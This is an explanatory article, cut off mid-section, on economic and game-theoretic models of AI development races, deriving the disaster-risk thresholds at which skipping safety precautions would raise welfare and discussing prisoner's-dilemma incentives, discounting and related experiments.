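# When Skipping Safety Precautions Could Raise Total Welfare: Weighing the Gain from a Faster AI Race against the Risk of Disaster

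## The question and the basic calculation

In an AI race, companies or countries compete to be first to build a more powerful AI system, and each developer chooses how much care to take. Safe development follows the safety precautions, while unsafe development skips them, which makes it faster and cheaper but raises the chance of disaster. Unsafe development is often worse for society. But faster progress brings medicines, cheaper goods and scientific results earlier, and these benefits could outweigh the danger if it is small enough. Economists and game theorists have tried to work out how small it would have to be.

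### What omitting a precaution looks like

Shorter testing is the simplest case of skipping a precaution. OpenAI gave its testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which draws on a Financial Times report from April 2025. People involved said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the new schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

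A developer can also skip a review, or release a system to everyone at once instead of starting with a few partners. Developers skip some precautions out of public view. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said AI companies have many times run models internally without deploying safeguards.

Keeping a precaution can be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Anthropic had just said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two companies might therefore release models on different timetables while both prepared to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did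 meet the critical level and needed stronger safeguards before release. ThePrint put OpenAI's annualised revenue at roughly $40 billion and Anthropic's at more than $65 billion, which gives some idea of the business at stake in a delay.

A race rewards developers for skipping safety precautions because the first to finish takes most of the winnings. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race, in which each developer has to complete a fixed number of steps. A safe developer pays a cost at every step and moves at normal speed. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves faster by a factor of *s*. If *s* is 1.5, a project that takes a safe developer 90 rounds takes an unsafe one 60. The unsafe developer then wins the final prize and a larger share of the income along the way, unless a disaster wipes out its earnings first. Members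 of the team wrote in The Conversation that when their simulated races were short, the competitors programmed to skip precautions every time always won.

### The basic test

Winning the race is good for the winner. Han and his co-authors also wanted to know when skipping safety precautions is good for society, that is, when the benefits exceed the risk of a setback or disaster.

Answering this question requires a measure of what is good for society and a way to handle chance. Social welfare is the total or average well-being of everyone counted. A new road that saves ten thousand commuters five minutes each but brings noise to ten households raises social welfare if the commuters gain more in total than the households lose. If the households were left out, the road would always look good, so it matters who is counted and over what period. Expected value is the average result of a gamble,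 calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning €200 has an expected value of €2.

Put together, these give the basic test. Omitting a precaution raises expected welfare only if the value of the time and cost saved exceeds the added probability of disaster multiplied by the loss:

G > Δp × L

Here G is the saving, Δp is the added probability of disaster and L is the loss if it happens. The product on the right is the added expected loss.

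Suppose a company has a new AI system ready and could skip a three-month safety test. The test costs $5 million, and each month of delay deprives the company and its users of benefits worth $20 million, so skipping it saves $65 million. Skipping it also raises the chance of a serious failure from 2 percent to 4 percent. If a failure would do $2 billion of damage, the added expected loss is 2 percent of $2 billion, or $40 million, and skipping the test raises expected welfare by $25 million. If a failure would do $5 billion of damage, the added expected loss is $100 million, and skipping the test lowers expected welfare by $35 million.

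Dividing the saving by the loss gives the break-even point. The company could accept an added probability of up to 3.25 percentage points if the loss were $2 billion, 1.3 points if it were $5 billion, and one in a million if it were $65 trillion.

The calculation should use only the added probability of disaster, since the company would face a 2 percent chance of failure even after testing. Multiplying the full 4 percent by $2 billion would give $80 million and wrongly lead the company to reject the omission. A disaster may also destroy the gain from going faster. In that case, the $65 million survives only 96 percent of the time, so its expected value is $62.4 million. This adjustment is small in the example but large when disaster is likely. At a 60 percent chance of disaster, the expected gain is only two-fifths of the full amount.

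The test also needs the loss and the saving in the same unit, usually money, which is awkward when people may die. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed estimating the value of a life from the risks people accept. If someone would take a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $400, the implied value of a life is 10,000 times $400, or $4 million. Critics reply that lives and money have no common measure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains. Defenders answer that such figures help a government with a fixed budget save as many people as it can.

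### One precaution at a time

Safety consists of separate measures, and the test applies to each of them as well as to the whole. The table adds two precautions to the example, assuming a failure would cause a loss of $2 billion.

| Precaution | Saved by omitting it | Added probability (percentage points) | Added expected loss | Net effect of omitting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second internal review | $12 million | 0.1 | $2 million | +$10 million |
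| Three-month safety test | $65 million | 2 | $40 million | +$25 million |
| Release to selected partners first | $30 million | 4 | $80 million | −$50 million |
| All three | $107 million | 6.1 | $122 million | −$15 million |

If the company must choose between all three precautions and none, it should keep them all. But it would do better to drop the review and the test and keep only the partner release, which comes out $35 million ahead of keeping all three. If the loss were halved to $1 billion, dropping all three would beat keeping all three by $46 million, but keeping only the partner release would raise that gain to $56 million. So even if unsafe development gives more welfare than safe development, some of the omitted precautions may still be worth their cost.

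The race model doesn't make this distinction. It assumes that the probability of disaster rises in proportion to the share of steps at which a developer ignores safety, so a developer that ignores safety half the time runs half the risk of one that always ignores it. Each omission adds the same amount of risk, and no precaution is more worth skipping than another. This keeps the mathematics simple, but a real developer would want to start by skipping the precautions that take the most time for the least protection.

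Adding up the rows of the table is valid only if the precautions guard against different failures. If a factory has three safety valves and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail together is one in a billion only if the failures are independent. But one fire could destroy all three, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, or one maintenance mistake could damage them all.

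The same overlap can mislead a developer who judges precautions one by one. Two reviews that look for the same flaws might cost $10 million each. Dropping either one adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a $2 billion failure, because the other still catches most problems. The added expected loss is only $4 million, so each review looks dispensable. But dropping both adds 5 percentage points, for an expected loss of $100 million against a saving of $20 million. The developer therefore has to redo the calculation after each omission, starting from the precautions that remain.

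### Best for one developer, best for everyone

So far the calculation has counted everyone's gains and losses together. A developer has reason to count differently, and when several developers compete, the outcome may be one that none of them wanted. Return to the safety test with a $5 billion loss, and let two companies face the same choice:

- Of the $65 million that skipping saves, the company keeps $15 million and its users get the other $50 million in earlier benefits.
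- A company that skips the test while its rival runs it also takes $45 million of business from the rival.
- After a failure, the company would bear $1 billion of the damage and other people the rest, so its own added expected loss is $20 million.

If its rival runs the test, a developer that skips it gains $15 million plus $45 million minus $20 million, or $40 million, so skipping is best for that developer.

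The rival can do the same arithmetic, so both developers skip the test. Neither then takes business from the other, and each is $5 million worse off than if both had run the test. Yet neither wants to go back to testing alone, because it would lose $45 million of business. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

To work out what is best for everyone, economists often imagine a social planner who makes decisions to maximise social welfare. Business that moves from one company to the other adds nothing to total welfare, and the whole $5 billion of damage counts. Each skipped test lowers social welfare by $35 million. The planner is only a benchmark, and one can object that a greater total does not entitle anyone to endanger people who never agreed to it.

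People in the industry describe their position in much the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if necessary. The signatories acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that his company pursues self-improving AI because this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that he did not necessarily think that greatly accelerating research was "the right collective action". These statements are consistent, because the best choice for one company may not be the best choice for everyone.

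*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Even this rule falls short of what a social planner would choose, because it leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses of everyone outside the companies.

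### Time and caution

The value of speed depends partly on discounting, which means counting a benefit as worth less the later it arrives. Someone who is indifferent between €97 today and €100 in a year discounts the future at about 3 percent a year. Gan uses a similar rate, 0.25 percent a month. At that rate, delaying a $1 billion benefit by three months costs about $7.5 million in present value.

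Speed can have value even without discounting. A medicine that arrives a year earlier helps an extra year's worth of patients, some of whom would otherwise have died waiting. Discounting also reduces the weight given to distant disasters. At 3 percent a year, a loss fifty years away counts for less than a quarter of the same loss today, so a high discount rate can make a reckless choice look good because the harm comes late.

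Risk aversion is a reluctance to gamble even when the odds are fair. A lottery ticket with an even chance of €100 or nothing has an expected value of €50, but a risk-averse person might prefer €30 for certain. Economists usually explain this by saying that extra money is worth less to people who already have more. The symbol γ stands for how quickly that value falls as wealth rises. A higher γ usually makes the unsafe course less attractive, because the riches that faster AI might bring count for less and a fall into poverty counts for more. Some people dispute this explanation, since a person's caution and the usefulness of money to that person may be separate things, in which case a single number cannot represent both.

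### Two meanings of "risk"

The word "risk" is confusing in this subject because it has several technical meanings. One is the probability of an unwanted event, as when a doctor says that a smoker's risk of dying early from a smoking-related disease is about 50 percent. Another is the expected loss, which is the probability of the event multiplied by its severity. This meaning entered risk analysis through a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety and is now standard in many technical fields.

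Confusing probability with expected loss can reverse the answer. In the safety-test example, skipping the test adds 2 percentage points to the probability of failure whether the damage would be $2 billion or $5 billion. If "risk" means probability, the two cases are equally risky. But the expected loss is $40 million in the first case and $100 million in the second, and only the first is less than the $65 million saved by skipping the test. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected loss of $100 million, so the company should run the test in that case too.

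Han and colleagues use "risk" to mean the probability of a disaster and compare it directly with the gain from speed. This works in their main model because an unsafe developer hit by a disaster loses exactly what it has earned, so a 30 percent probability of disaster is also an expected loss of 30 percent of the earnings. The risk threshold is the disaster risk at which safe and unsafe development give equal welfare, and a formula for it therefore needs no separate figure for the damage. If a disaster also destroyed things the developer never owned, a 30 percent risk would mean an expected loss of more than 30 percent of the earnings.

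Some authors instead state the danger as a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding hazard rates over time overstates the total probability of disaster. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent, as Gan notes, slightly less than the 12 percent you get by adding. At 10 percent a month, the probability over a year is about 70 percent, while adding gives an impossible 120 percent.

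## The risk threshold in the race model

To find the risk threshold, Han and colleagues compare a race in which both teams follow the safety precautions throughout with one in which both teams always omit them. They don't consider which race the teams would end up in if each chose for itself.

### The rules of the race

The teams want to be first to dominate some field with AI, and a safe team needs W rounds to get there. In every round, both teams sell intermediate products in a market worth a fixed amount b, which they divide in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish also wins a prize B, and teams that finish together share it.

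Precautions reduce a safe team's payoff by c per round. An unsafe team works s times as fast and needs W/s rounds, so a round is best read as a period of time, such as a month.

An unsafe team faces two risks. In each round, there is a probability pfo that someone finds out about the missing precautions. Customers then avoid the team's product, and the team earns nothing that round. There is also a probability p, over the whole race, of a disaster in which the team loses everything it has earned, including the prize. Nobody outside the team loses anything in the disaster.

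The paper's short-race example uses the following values. The money has no currency, since only the proportions matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Rounds a safe team needs | 100 |
| b | Market income per round, for both teams together | 4 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| c | Cost of precautions per round | 1 |
| s | Speed advantage | 1.5 |
| pfo | Probability per round that someone discovers the omission | 0.5 |
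| p | Disaster risk if a team always omits precautions | the unknown |

### What each team earns

Two safe teams move at the same speed, so each gets half the market and pays for its precautions. Han and colleagues write this payoff per round as π11:

π11 = b/2 − c

With the values in the table, each safe team earns 2 − 1 = 1 per round.

Two unsafe teams also move at the same speed and have no safety cost, but either may lose its customers for a round. With probability (1 − pfo)² nobody discovers either team, and each earns b/2. With probability pfo(1 − pfo) a given team escapes while its rival does not, and that team takes the whole market. Adding these cases gives the payoff π22:

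π22 = (1 − pfo²) × b/2

At pfo = 0.5, a team has a one-in-four chance of earning 2 and a one-in-four chance of earning 4, which averages 1.5 per round. The pair loses income only when both teams are discovered in the same round, because a customer who leaves one unsafe team otherwise buys from the other.

Each team also expects half of the prize, B/2. Safe teams spread this over W rounds, which adds B/(2W) to their average payoff per round. Unsafe teams spread it over W/s rounds, which adds sB/(2W). In the example, the prize is worth 50 per round to a safe team and 75 to an unsafe one.

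### The general formula

A safe team therefore averages 51 per round. An unsafe team averages 76.5 per round if no disaster strikes, and it keeps these earnings with probability 1 − p. Safe development gives the higher welfare when

B/(2W) + π11 > (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + π22)

Multiplying both sides by 2W and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > 1 − (B + 2Wπ11) / (sB + 2Wπ22)

The fraction is the safe pair's score divided by the unsafe pair's score before any disaster. In the example it is 51/76.5, or two-thirds, so unsafe development can lose up to a third of its earnings and still match the safe pair's score. This puts the risk threshold at about 33 percent. Two unsafe teams would average 61.2 per round at a disaster risk of 20 percent, which is more than the safe pair's 51, but only 38.25 at a risk of 50 percent.

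A 33 percent chance of disaster is a startlingly high risk to accept for speed. The formula combines two gains from skipping precautions, which are reaching the prize sooner and avoiding the cost of safety. Han and colleagues isolate each gain by looking at very short and very long races.

### Short races

In a short race the prize dwarfs the income along the way. The example qualifies, since the prize comes to 100 per round and the market to only 4. Dropping the small terms leaves B/(sB) in the fraction, and the threshold becomes

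p > 1 − 1/s

The threshold, 1 − 1/s, is the share of time that unsafe development saves. An unsafe team with a speed advantage of s = 1.5 finishes in two-thirds of the time, so it saves one-third, and the threshold is one-third. The threshold is 9 percent when s = 1.1 and 50 percent when s = 2.

The threshold does not depend on the size of the prize, because both sides of the comparison are proportional to it. Monitoring barely changes the threshold. Even if unsafe teams were detected in every round, they would lose only their small market income, and the threshold in the example would fall from 33 percent to 32 percent.

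*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), by the same group, keeps this boundary and tests speed advantages of up to 5. At a speed advantage of 5, the threshold is 80 percent, so two teams that finish in a fifth of the time would count as better off even if each had a four-in-five chance of losing everything.

### Long races

In a long race the prize is so distant that the income along the way outweighs it. Han and colleagues use a race of a million rounds, in which the prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 per round to the 4 from the market. Dropping the prize from the general formula leaves 1 − π11/π22, which is

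p > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − pfo²))

In a long race, speed no longer affects the risk threshold. Two equally fast teams split the same market whether both are fast or both are slow, and the prize that speed would bring closer matters little. The gain from unsafe development is the saved cost of safety precautions.

With no monitoring, the threshold is 2c/b, the share of a safe team's revenue spent on precautions. In the example, a safe team spends 1 out of 2, so the threshold is 50 percent. Few real companies spend half their revenue on safety, and the threshold falls in proportion to the cost. If precautions took 10 percent of revenue, the threshold would be 10 percent. If they took all of it, two safe teams would earn nothing, and no disaster risk short of certainty would make them better off than two unsafe teams.

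Monitoring lowers the threshold because it takes income away from unsafe teams. When the probability of discovery (pfo) is 0.1, they average 1.98 per round and the threshold is about 49 percent. When pfo is 0.9, they average only 0.38, less than the 1 that safe teams earn, so unsafe development is never better, even with no risk of disaster. This holds whenever pfo is above about 0.71. Han and colleagues also consider a harsher penalty, under which a discovered team loses its income for a large part of the remaining race. The result for a long race is then the same as if discovery were certain in every round, while the result for a short race does not change.

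The threshold in a long race therefore depends on how strictly someone punishes developers for skipping safety precautions, as well as on how dangerous skipping them is. If a government closes down every unsafe product, unsafe development scores badly in the model whether or not the products were harmful.

The threshold changes gradually between the two extremes. The percentages below come from putting other race lengths into the paper's general formula and keeping the example's other values.

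| Rounds for a safe team | pfo = 0.1 | pfo = 0.5 | pfo = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 33% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 33% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 33% | Safe always better |
| 1,000,000 | 49% | 33% | Safe always better |

The middle column stays at 33 percent by coincidence. At pfo = 0.5, unsafe teams earn 1.5 times as much market income per round as safe teams, the same ratio as their speed advantage.

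The number of teams also affects the threshold, but only in the long race. For N teams, Han and colleagues find that the short-race threshold is still 1 − 1/s, while the long-race threshold without monitoring is Nc/b. The long-race threshold grows with N because every team pays for its own precautions while the market stays the same size, and the formula counts the whole saving from skipping them as a gain. With b = 6 and c = 1, the threshold rises from 33 percent for two teams to 83 percent for five.

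### Averages and totals

Both limits depend on measuring welfare as the average payoff per round. An unsafe pair wins the same prize of 10,000 as a safe pair, but the prize is averaged over 66⅔ rounds instead of 100, so finishing sooner counts as earning more.

Han and colleagues have good reason to include a player's average payoff over all rounds in their model. They work in evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people copy those who do well. The average is the field's usual measure of success, and it determines how often others imitate a player. But Han and colleagues also use it to measure social welfare, and a measure that predicts whom people copy may not reflect how well off the players are.

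Totals for a single race lead to a very different answer. The paper does not report these totals, but they can be calculated from its inputs. The table shows each team's expected payoff before accounting for the risk of disaster.

| | Two safe teams | Two unsafe teams |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the race | 100 rounds | 66⅔ rounds |
| Market income per round, after costs | 1 | 1.5 |
| Market income over the race | 100 | 100 |
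| Expected share of the prize | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Average per round | 51 | 76.5 |

The totals are equal, so any disaster risk at all makes the unsafe race worse, and the threshold falls from 33 percent to zero.

That the totals match exactly is an accident of the chosen numbers, but a threshold close to zero is not. In terms of totals, the general condition for safety to be better is

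p > 1 − (B + 2Wπ11) / (B + 2Wπ22/s)

When the prize is much larger than everything else, the fraction is close to 1 and the threshold is close to zero, whatever the speed advantage. For example, without monitoring, an unsafe team's total would be 5,133 and the threshold would be about 0.6 percent.

This calculation may slightly understate the unsafe teams' total, because they have 33⅓ rounds left over when they finish. If they go on selling products and earn 1.5 in each of those rounds, their total rises to 5,150 and the threshold to about 1 percent.

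Giving both pairs the same number of rounds barely changes the long-race result, which stays at about 49 percent when pfo is 0.1. Teams earn income every round, so a team that earns twice as much per round has about twice as much at the end of the same period. The per-round average is misleading only for the prize, which a team collects once.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used totals in a later study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which pairs of paid volunteers played two companies in a race. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. Speed determined who was ahead at the end but not when the race ended. The prize was 100, the market income and safety cost were the same as in the earlier example, and nobody monitored the players.

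If two players always choose the safe option, each can expect half the prize plus 1 for each of nine rounds, or 59. If both always choose the unsafe option, each can expect half the prize plus 2 for each of nine rounds, or 68, multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han put the break-even risk at about 13 percent, which is the saved safety cost of 9 divided by 68. With the same numbers, the 2020 formula gives about 37 percent, mostly because it includes a reward for shortening the race, which nobody can do in this game.

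More recently, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game in groups of up to five. They report no threshold for the larger groups, but the same arithmetic applied to their rules gives about 20 percent for three players and 33 percent for five. The threshold rises because, as in the long race, each extra player adds a safety cost without enlarging the market or the prize.

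### When one race follows another

There is a reasonable case for using averages if a new race starts whenever the last one ends, because teams can use the time they save to compete in another. Over 200 rounds, safe teams complete two races and earn 10,200 each, while unsafe teams complete three and earn 15,300 each before accounting for disaster risk. If a team hit by a disaster loses only its earnings from that race, safe and unsafe teams have equal expected earnings at a disaster risk of one-third, which matches the short-race formula.

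Some AI development resembles a series of races, in which a company that finishes one model starts on the next. Members of Han's team wrote in The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* that there are hundreds of AI races with different goals, from marketing to military hardware. A team that wins one early could move its staff to another.

This defence works only if prizes of similar size keep coming and the teams can carry on after a disaster, however. Suppose instead that a disaster wipes out the current race's earnings and stops both teams from racing again. Over the same 200 rounds, the threshold drops from 33 percent to about 19 percent, because an early disaster also deprives them of the later prizes. If the disaster took their past winnings as well, the threshold would be about 13 percent.

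The defence is weakest for a one-time goal, such as building the first AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because there is no second prize of that kind to move on to. Han and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, which treats even artificial general intelligence (an AI with the full range of human abilities) as the prize of one race, although they expect it to require solving several problems that take different lengths of time. They leave a model of combined races to future work.

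### What an earlier prize is worth

A zero threshold for a single race is too strict if people would rather have the prize sooner. Discounting is a compromise between using totals, which gives no weight to early arrival, and using averages, which gives it a great deal.

Suppose the safe race in the example takes 20 years, so that each round lasts a little over ten weeks. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the unsafe teams finish after 13.3 years and win the prize 6.7 years earlier. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, getting the prize that much earlier makes it worth about 1.22 times as much. The unsafe teams can therefore accept a disaster risk of at most 1 − 1/1.22, or about 18 percent. This estimate leaves out the market income, which is only 2 percent of the total.

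For a discount rate r and t years saved, the threshold is

p > 1 − 1/(1 + r)^t

The length of the race matters here, as the next table shows for the same discount rate and speed advantage. The race model paper includes neither the table nor the formula.

| Safe race | Unsafe race | Time saved | Threshold with discounting | Threshold from 1 − 1/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 12 months | 6 months | 1.5% | 33% |
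| 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | 3% | 33% |
| 20 years | 13.3 years | 6.7 years | 18% | 33% |
| 41 years | 27.3 years | 13.7 years | 33% | 33% |
| 60 years | 40 years | 20 years | 45% | 33% |

The per-round formula treats a saving of six months out of eighteen the same as a saving of twenty years out of sixty. With discounting, the first saving is worth very little and the second a lot. The two methods agree for a race of about 41 years. The per-round formula allows more risk than the discounted method in shorter races and less in longer ones.

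The discount rate matters as much as the length of the race. For a 20-year race, a rate of 1 percent a year lowers the threshold to about 6 percent, and a rate of 5 percent raises it to about 28 percent. The threshold reaches the original formula's 33 percent at a rate of about 6.3 percent.

Gan applies the same reasoning to companies that follow a common rule. Because they all arrive together, speeding up cannot win any of them a larger share of the prize. Arriving earlier helps them only because a later prize is discounted. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a one-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the prize by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

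Gan's scenario also shows that expected value per month can be a badly misleading measure when there is only one prize. If the prize is worth 100, the 18-month race, with its 75 percent risk of catastrophe, has an expected value of 25. The 69-month common rule, with its 4.1 percent risk, has an expected value of 95.9. Both work out to 1.39 per month, so the measure rates them equally. Discounting both prizes back to the start at Gan's rate gives about 24 for the race and 81 for the common rule. The extra 51 months reduce the prize's value by only about 12 percent, far less than they reduce the risk of catastrophe.

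### Simplifications behind the thresholds

The phrase "the race for AI supremacy" in the preprint's title became "an Idealised AI Race" in the published version. Han and colleagues intended a simple model that others could build on, and two of its simplifications directly affect the threshold.

First, the model assumes that a team following every precaution has no chance of disaster, so p is both the total risk of unsafe development and the risk it adds. Real precautions leave some danger, as the 4.1 percent in Gan's coordinated case illustrates. If safe development has a disaster risk of q, the short-race threshold becomes 1 − (1 − q)/s. With q at 10 percent and s at 1.5, unsafe development breaks even at a disaster risk of 40 percent. The added risk is then 30 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original formula. The original formula therefore understates the total risk at which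 unsafe development breaks even and overstates the added risk at that point.

Second, the model assumes that teams can go faster only by skipping safety precautions. In practice, they can also hire better engineers or buy more chips. The companies in Gan's model speed up by moving computing power from customers to research, with the same share going to safety. If a safe team could reach a speed of 1.2 in these ways, an unsafe team with a speed of 1.5 would be only 1.25 times as fast, and the short-race threshold would fall from 33 percent to 20 percent.

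Extra effort may also save less time than a fixed s suggests. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of its computing power devoted to research takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this small because the company's stock of chips keeps growing while it works. Doubling the halved share therefore makes the company only about 1.23 times as fast.

Skipping safety precautions can even slow a team down. Han and colleagues note that the race could take longer if unsafe work is discovered or the public loses trust in AI, and that their model leaves out both effects. Suppose repairs and investigations added a quarter to the unsafe teams' work in the short-race example. These teams would need about 83 rounds instead of 67, their actual speed advantage would be 1.2, and the per-round threshold would be about 17 percent. If the repairs added half to their work, they would finish no sooner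 than the safe teams, and the threshold would be close to zero even with averages per round.

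## When developers' choices depart from the social optimum

Comparing two safe teams with two unsafe ones shows which race produces more welfare, but teams may end up in the worse one. To predict what teams will do, Han and colleagues let them choose for themselves and copy those that do well.

### Copying successful teams

The simulation typically has 100 teams, which race each other in pairs. A team can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, meaning it takes precautions until its rival stops taking them.

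From time to time, a team compares its average payoff with that of another team and may adopt the other's strategy. The probability that it switches is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other team's payoff − own payoff)))

The number β measures how strongly teams respond to differences in payoff. If two teams earn the same, the probability that one copies the other's strategy is one-half. At β = 1, the value in most of the group's examples, the probability is 73 percent when the other team earns 1 more per round and over 99 percent when it earns 5 more. Teams also occasionally try a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

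Developers in this model do not plan ahead. Unsafe development spreads if unsafe teams earn more on average than safe ones, and the risk of disaster limits its spread only by lowering unsafe teams' average earnings.

The next table gives the payoffs per round in the short-race example, with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 50 percent chance of discovery in each round.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
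|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 51 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe team, before any disaster | 151.2 | 76.5 |

When a safe team competes with an unsafe one, the unsafe team wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time safe development would take, and the safe team keeps only its market income.

At a disaster risk of 50 percent, an unsafe team's payoffs fall by half, to 75.6 against a safe rival and 38.25 against an unsafe one. A safe team still earns less against either rival, so unsafe development spreads until every team averages 38.25, although they would average 51 if they all took precautions.

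Conditional safety offers little protection in a short race. The conditional team drops its precautions one round after its rival does, and by then it is half a step behind. A rival that never slows down keeps that lead and wins the prize.

### The three zones

At a disaster risk of 70 percent, an unsafe team earns 45.4 against a safe rival and 23 against an unsafe one. A team with a safe rival now does better by staying safe, which earns it 51, while a team with an unsafe rival does better by being unsafe too. Once all teams make the same choice, safe or unsafe, that choice can therefore persist.

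To decide which strategy is more likely to take over, Han and colleagues use risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to follow either strategy. The "risk" here is uncertainty about the rival, not the risk of disaster. At 70 percent, a safe team averages 26.4 across the two kinds of rival and an unsafe team averages 34.2, so unsafe development is risk-dominant. In a large population, unsafe teams therefore displace safe ones more easily than safe teams displace unsafe ones.

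The boundary is simple to derive for a short race, where only the prize matters. Against a safe rival, a safe team earns B/(2W) per round, and against an unsafe rival it earns nothing. An unsafe team earns sB/W against a safe rival and sB/(2W) against an unsafe one, and keeps these earnings with probability 1 − p. Safety is risk-dominant when

B/(2W) > (1 − p) × (sB/W + sB/(2W))

The bracket adds up to 3sB/(2W), so the condition becomes

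p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the boundary is 78 percent, or 77 percent if the small market income is included. This boundary and the welfare threshold of 1 − 1/s divide short races into three zones.

| Disaster risk | Gives the teams more welfare | What teams choose | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development | Dilemma |
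| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | Compliance |

The dilemma zone is widest when skipping precautions saves little time. At a speed advantage of 1.1, it covers disaster risks from 9 to 70 percent, but at an advantage of 5, only those from 80 to 93 percent. A team that is barely faster than its rival still takes the whole prize instead of half, so the private reward for skipping precautions is large even when society gains almost nothing from the extra speed.

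Teams in the compliance zone can still get stuck racing unsafely. At a disaster risk of 80 percent, unsafe teams that race one another get an average payoff of 15.3, and a team that turned safe on its own would drop to 1.8. Safe teams begin to do better than unsafe ones only once they make up about 39 percent of the population. In the model, random experiments eventually produce enough safe teams, but this could take a very long time. A team benefits from turning safe alone only at a disaster risk of about 98 percent.

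The zones also have the same weakness as the welfare threshold, which favors faster races because it averages the prize over fewer rounds. If welfare and success instead depend on totals for a single race, the innovation zone almost disappears and the dilemma zone covers every risk up to about two-thirds. For a 20-year race discounted at 3 percent a year, the dilemma zone covers risks from about 18 to 73 percent.

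### More than two teams

More competitors make the dilemma worse. For a short race between N teams, Han and colleagues find that safety is risk-dominant when

p > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. This sum appears because an unsafe team may have the prize to itself, share it with one other unsafe team, share it with two, and so on. A safe team wins a share only if all N teams are safe.

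| Teams | Safety gives more welfare above | Teams choose safety above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

Adding teams doesn't change the welfare threshold, because all the teams still finish together and share one prize. But it does increase each team's incentive to skip precautions. At a disaster risk of 80 percent, a team that skips precautions while all the others take them can expect 30 per round from the prize. That is less than the 50 it would get by taking precautions in a two-team race, but more than the 20 it would get in a five-team race.

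### Long races and the reversed dilemma

In a long race, where market income matters more than the prize, teams can also be too careful by the model's standard. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* describes a range of low risks in which teams choose safety even though unsafe development would produce higher total welfare, so regulators would need to encourage the unsafe choice.

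Whether this happens depends on how often someone discovers that a developer has skipped precautions. The boundaries below come from the model's payoffs for a million-round race, with the same values as before.

| Probability of discovery per round | Safety gives more welfare above | Teams choose safety above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% |

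With little or no monitoring, teams still face the ordinary dilemma and take too much risk. The order of the boundaries reverses once the probability of discovery exceeds about 0.18.

Suppose the probability that someone discovers a team's safety omission is 0.5 and the disaster risk is 20 percent. Two unsafe teams then expect 1.2 each per round, and two safe teams get 1 each. If only one team is unsafe, it expects 0.96 and its safe rival expects 1.8, because customers switch to the rival when the omission is discovered. Each team is therefore better off being safe whatever the other does, so both choose safety and get 1 instead of the 1.2 they would expect if both were unsafe.

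This is weak support for encouraging unsafe work. The extra 0.2 comes from saving the cost of precautions, and the calculation counts only the teams' earnings. It leaves out the precautions' value to customers, who cared enough about them to abandon a product that lacked them.

### An experiment with people

The zones imply that behaviour changes sharply with the disaster risk. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this with their two-player race. The volunteers chose again in every round, after seeing both players' earlier moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

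A disaster can happen only to a player who wins or ties, and it wipes out only that player's earnings. As in the race model, its probability is proportional to the share of unsafe rounds. The maximum probability was 10 percent for some pairs, 60 percent for others and 90 percent for the rest.

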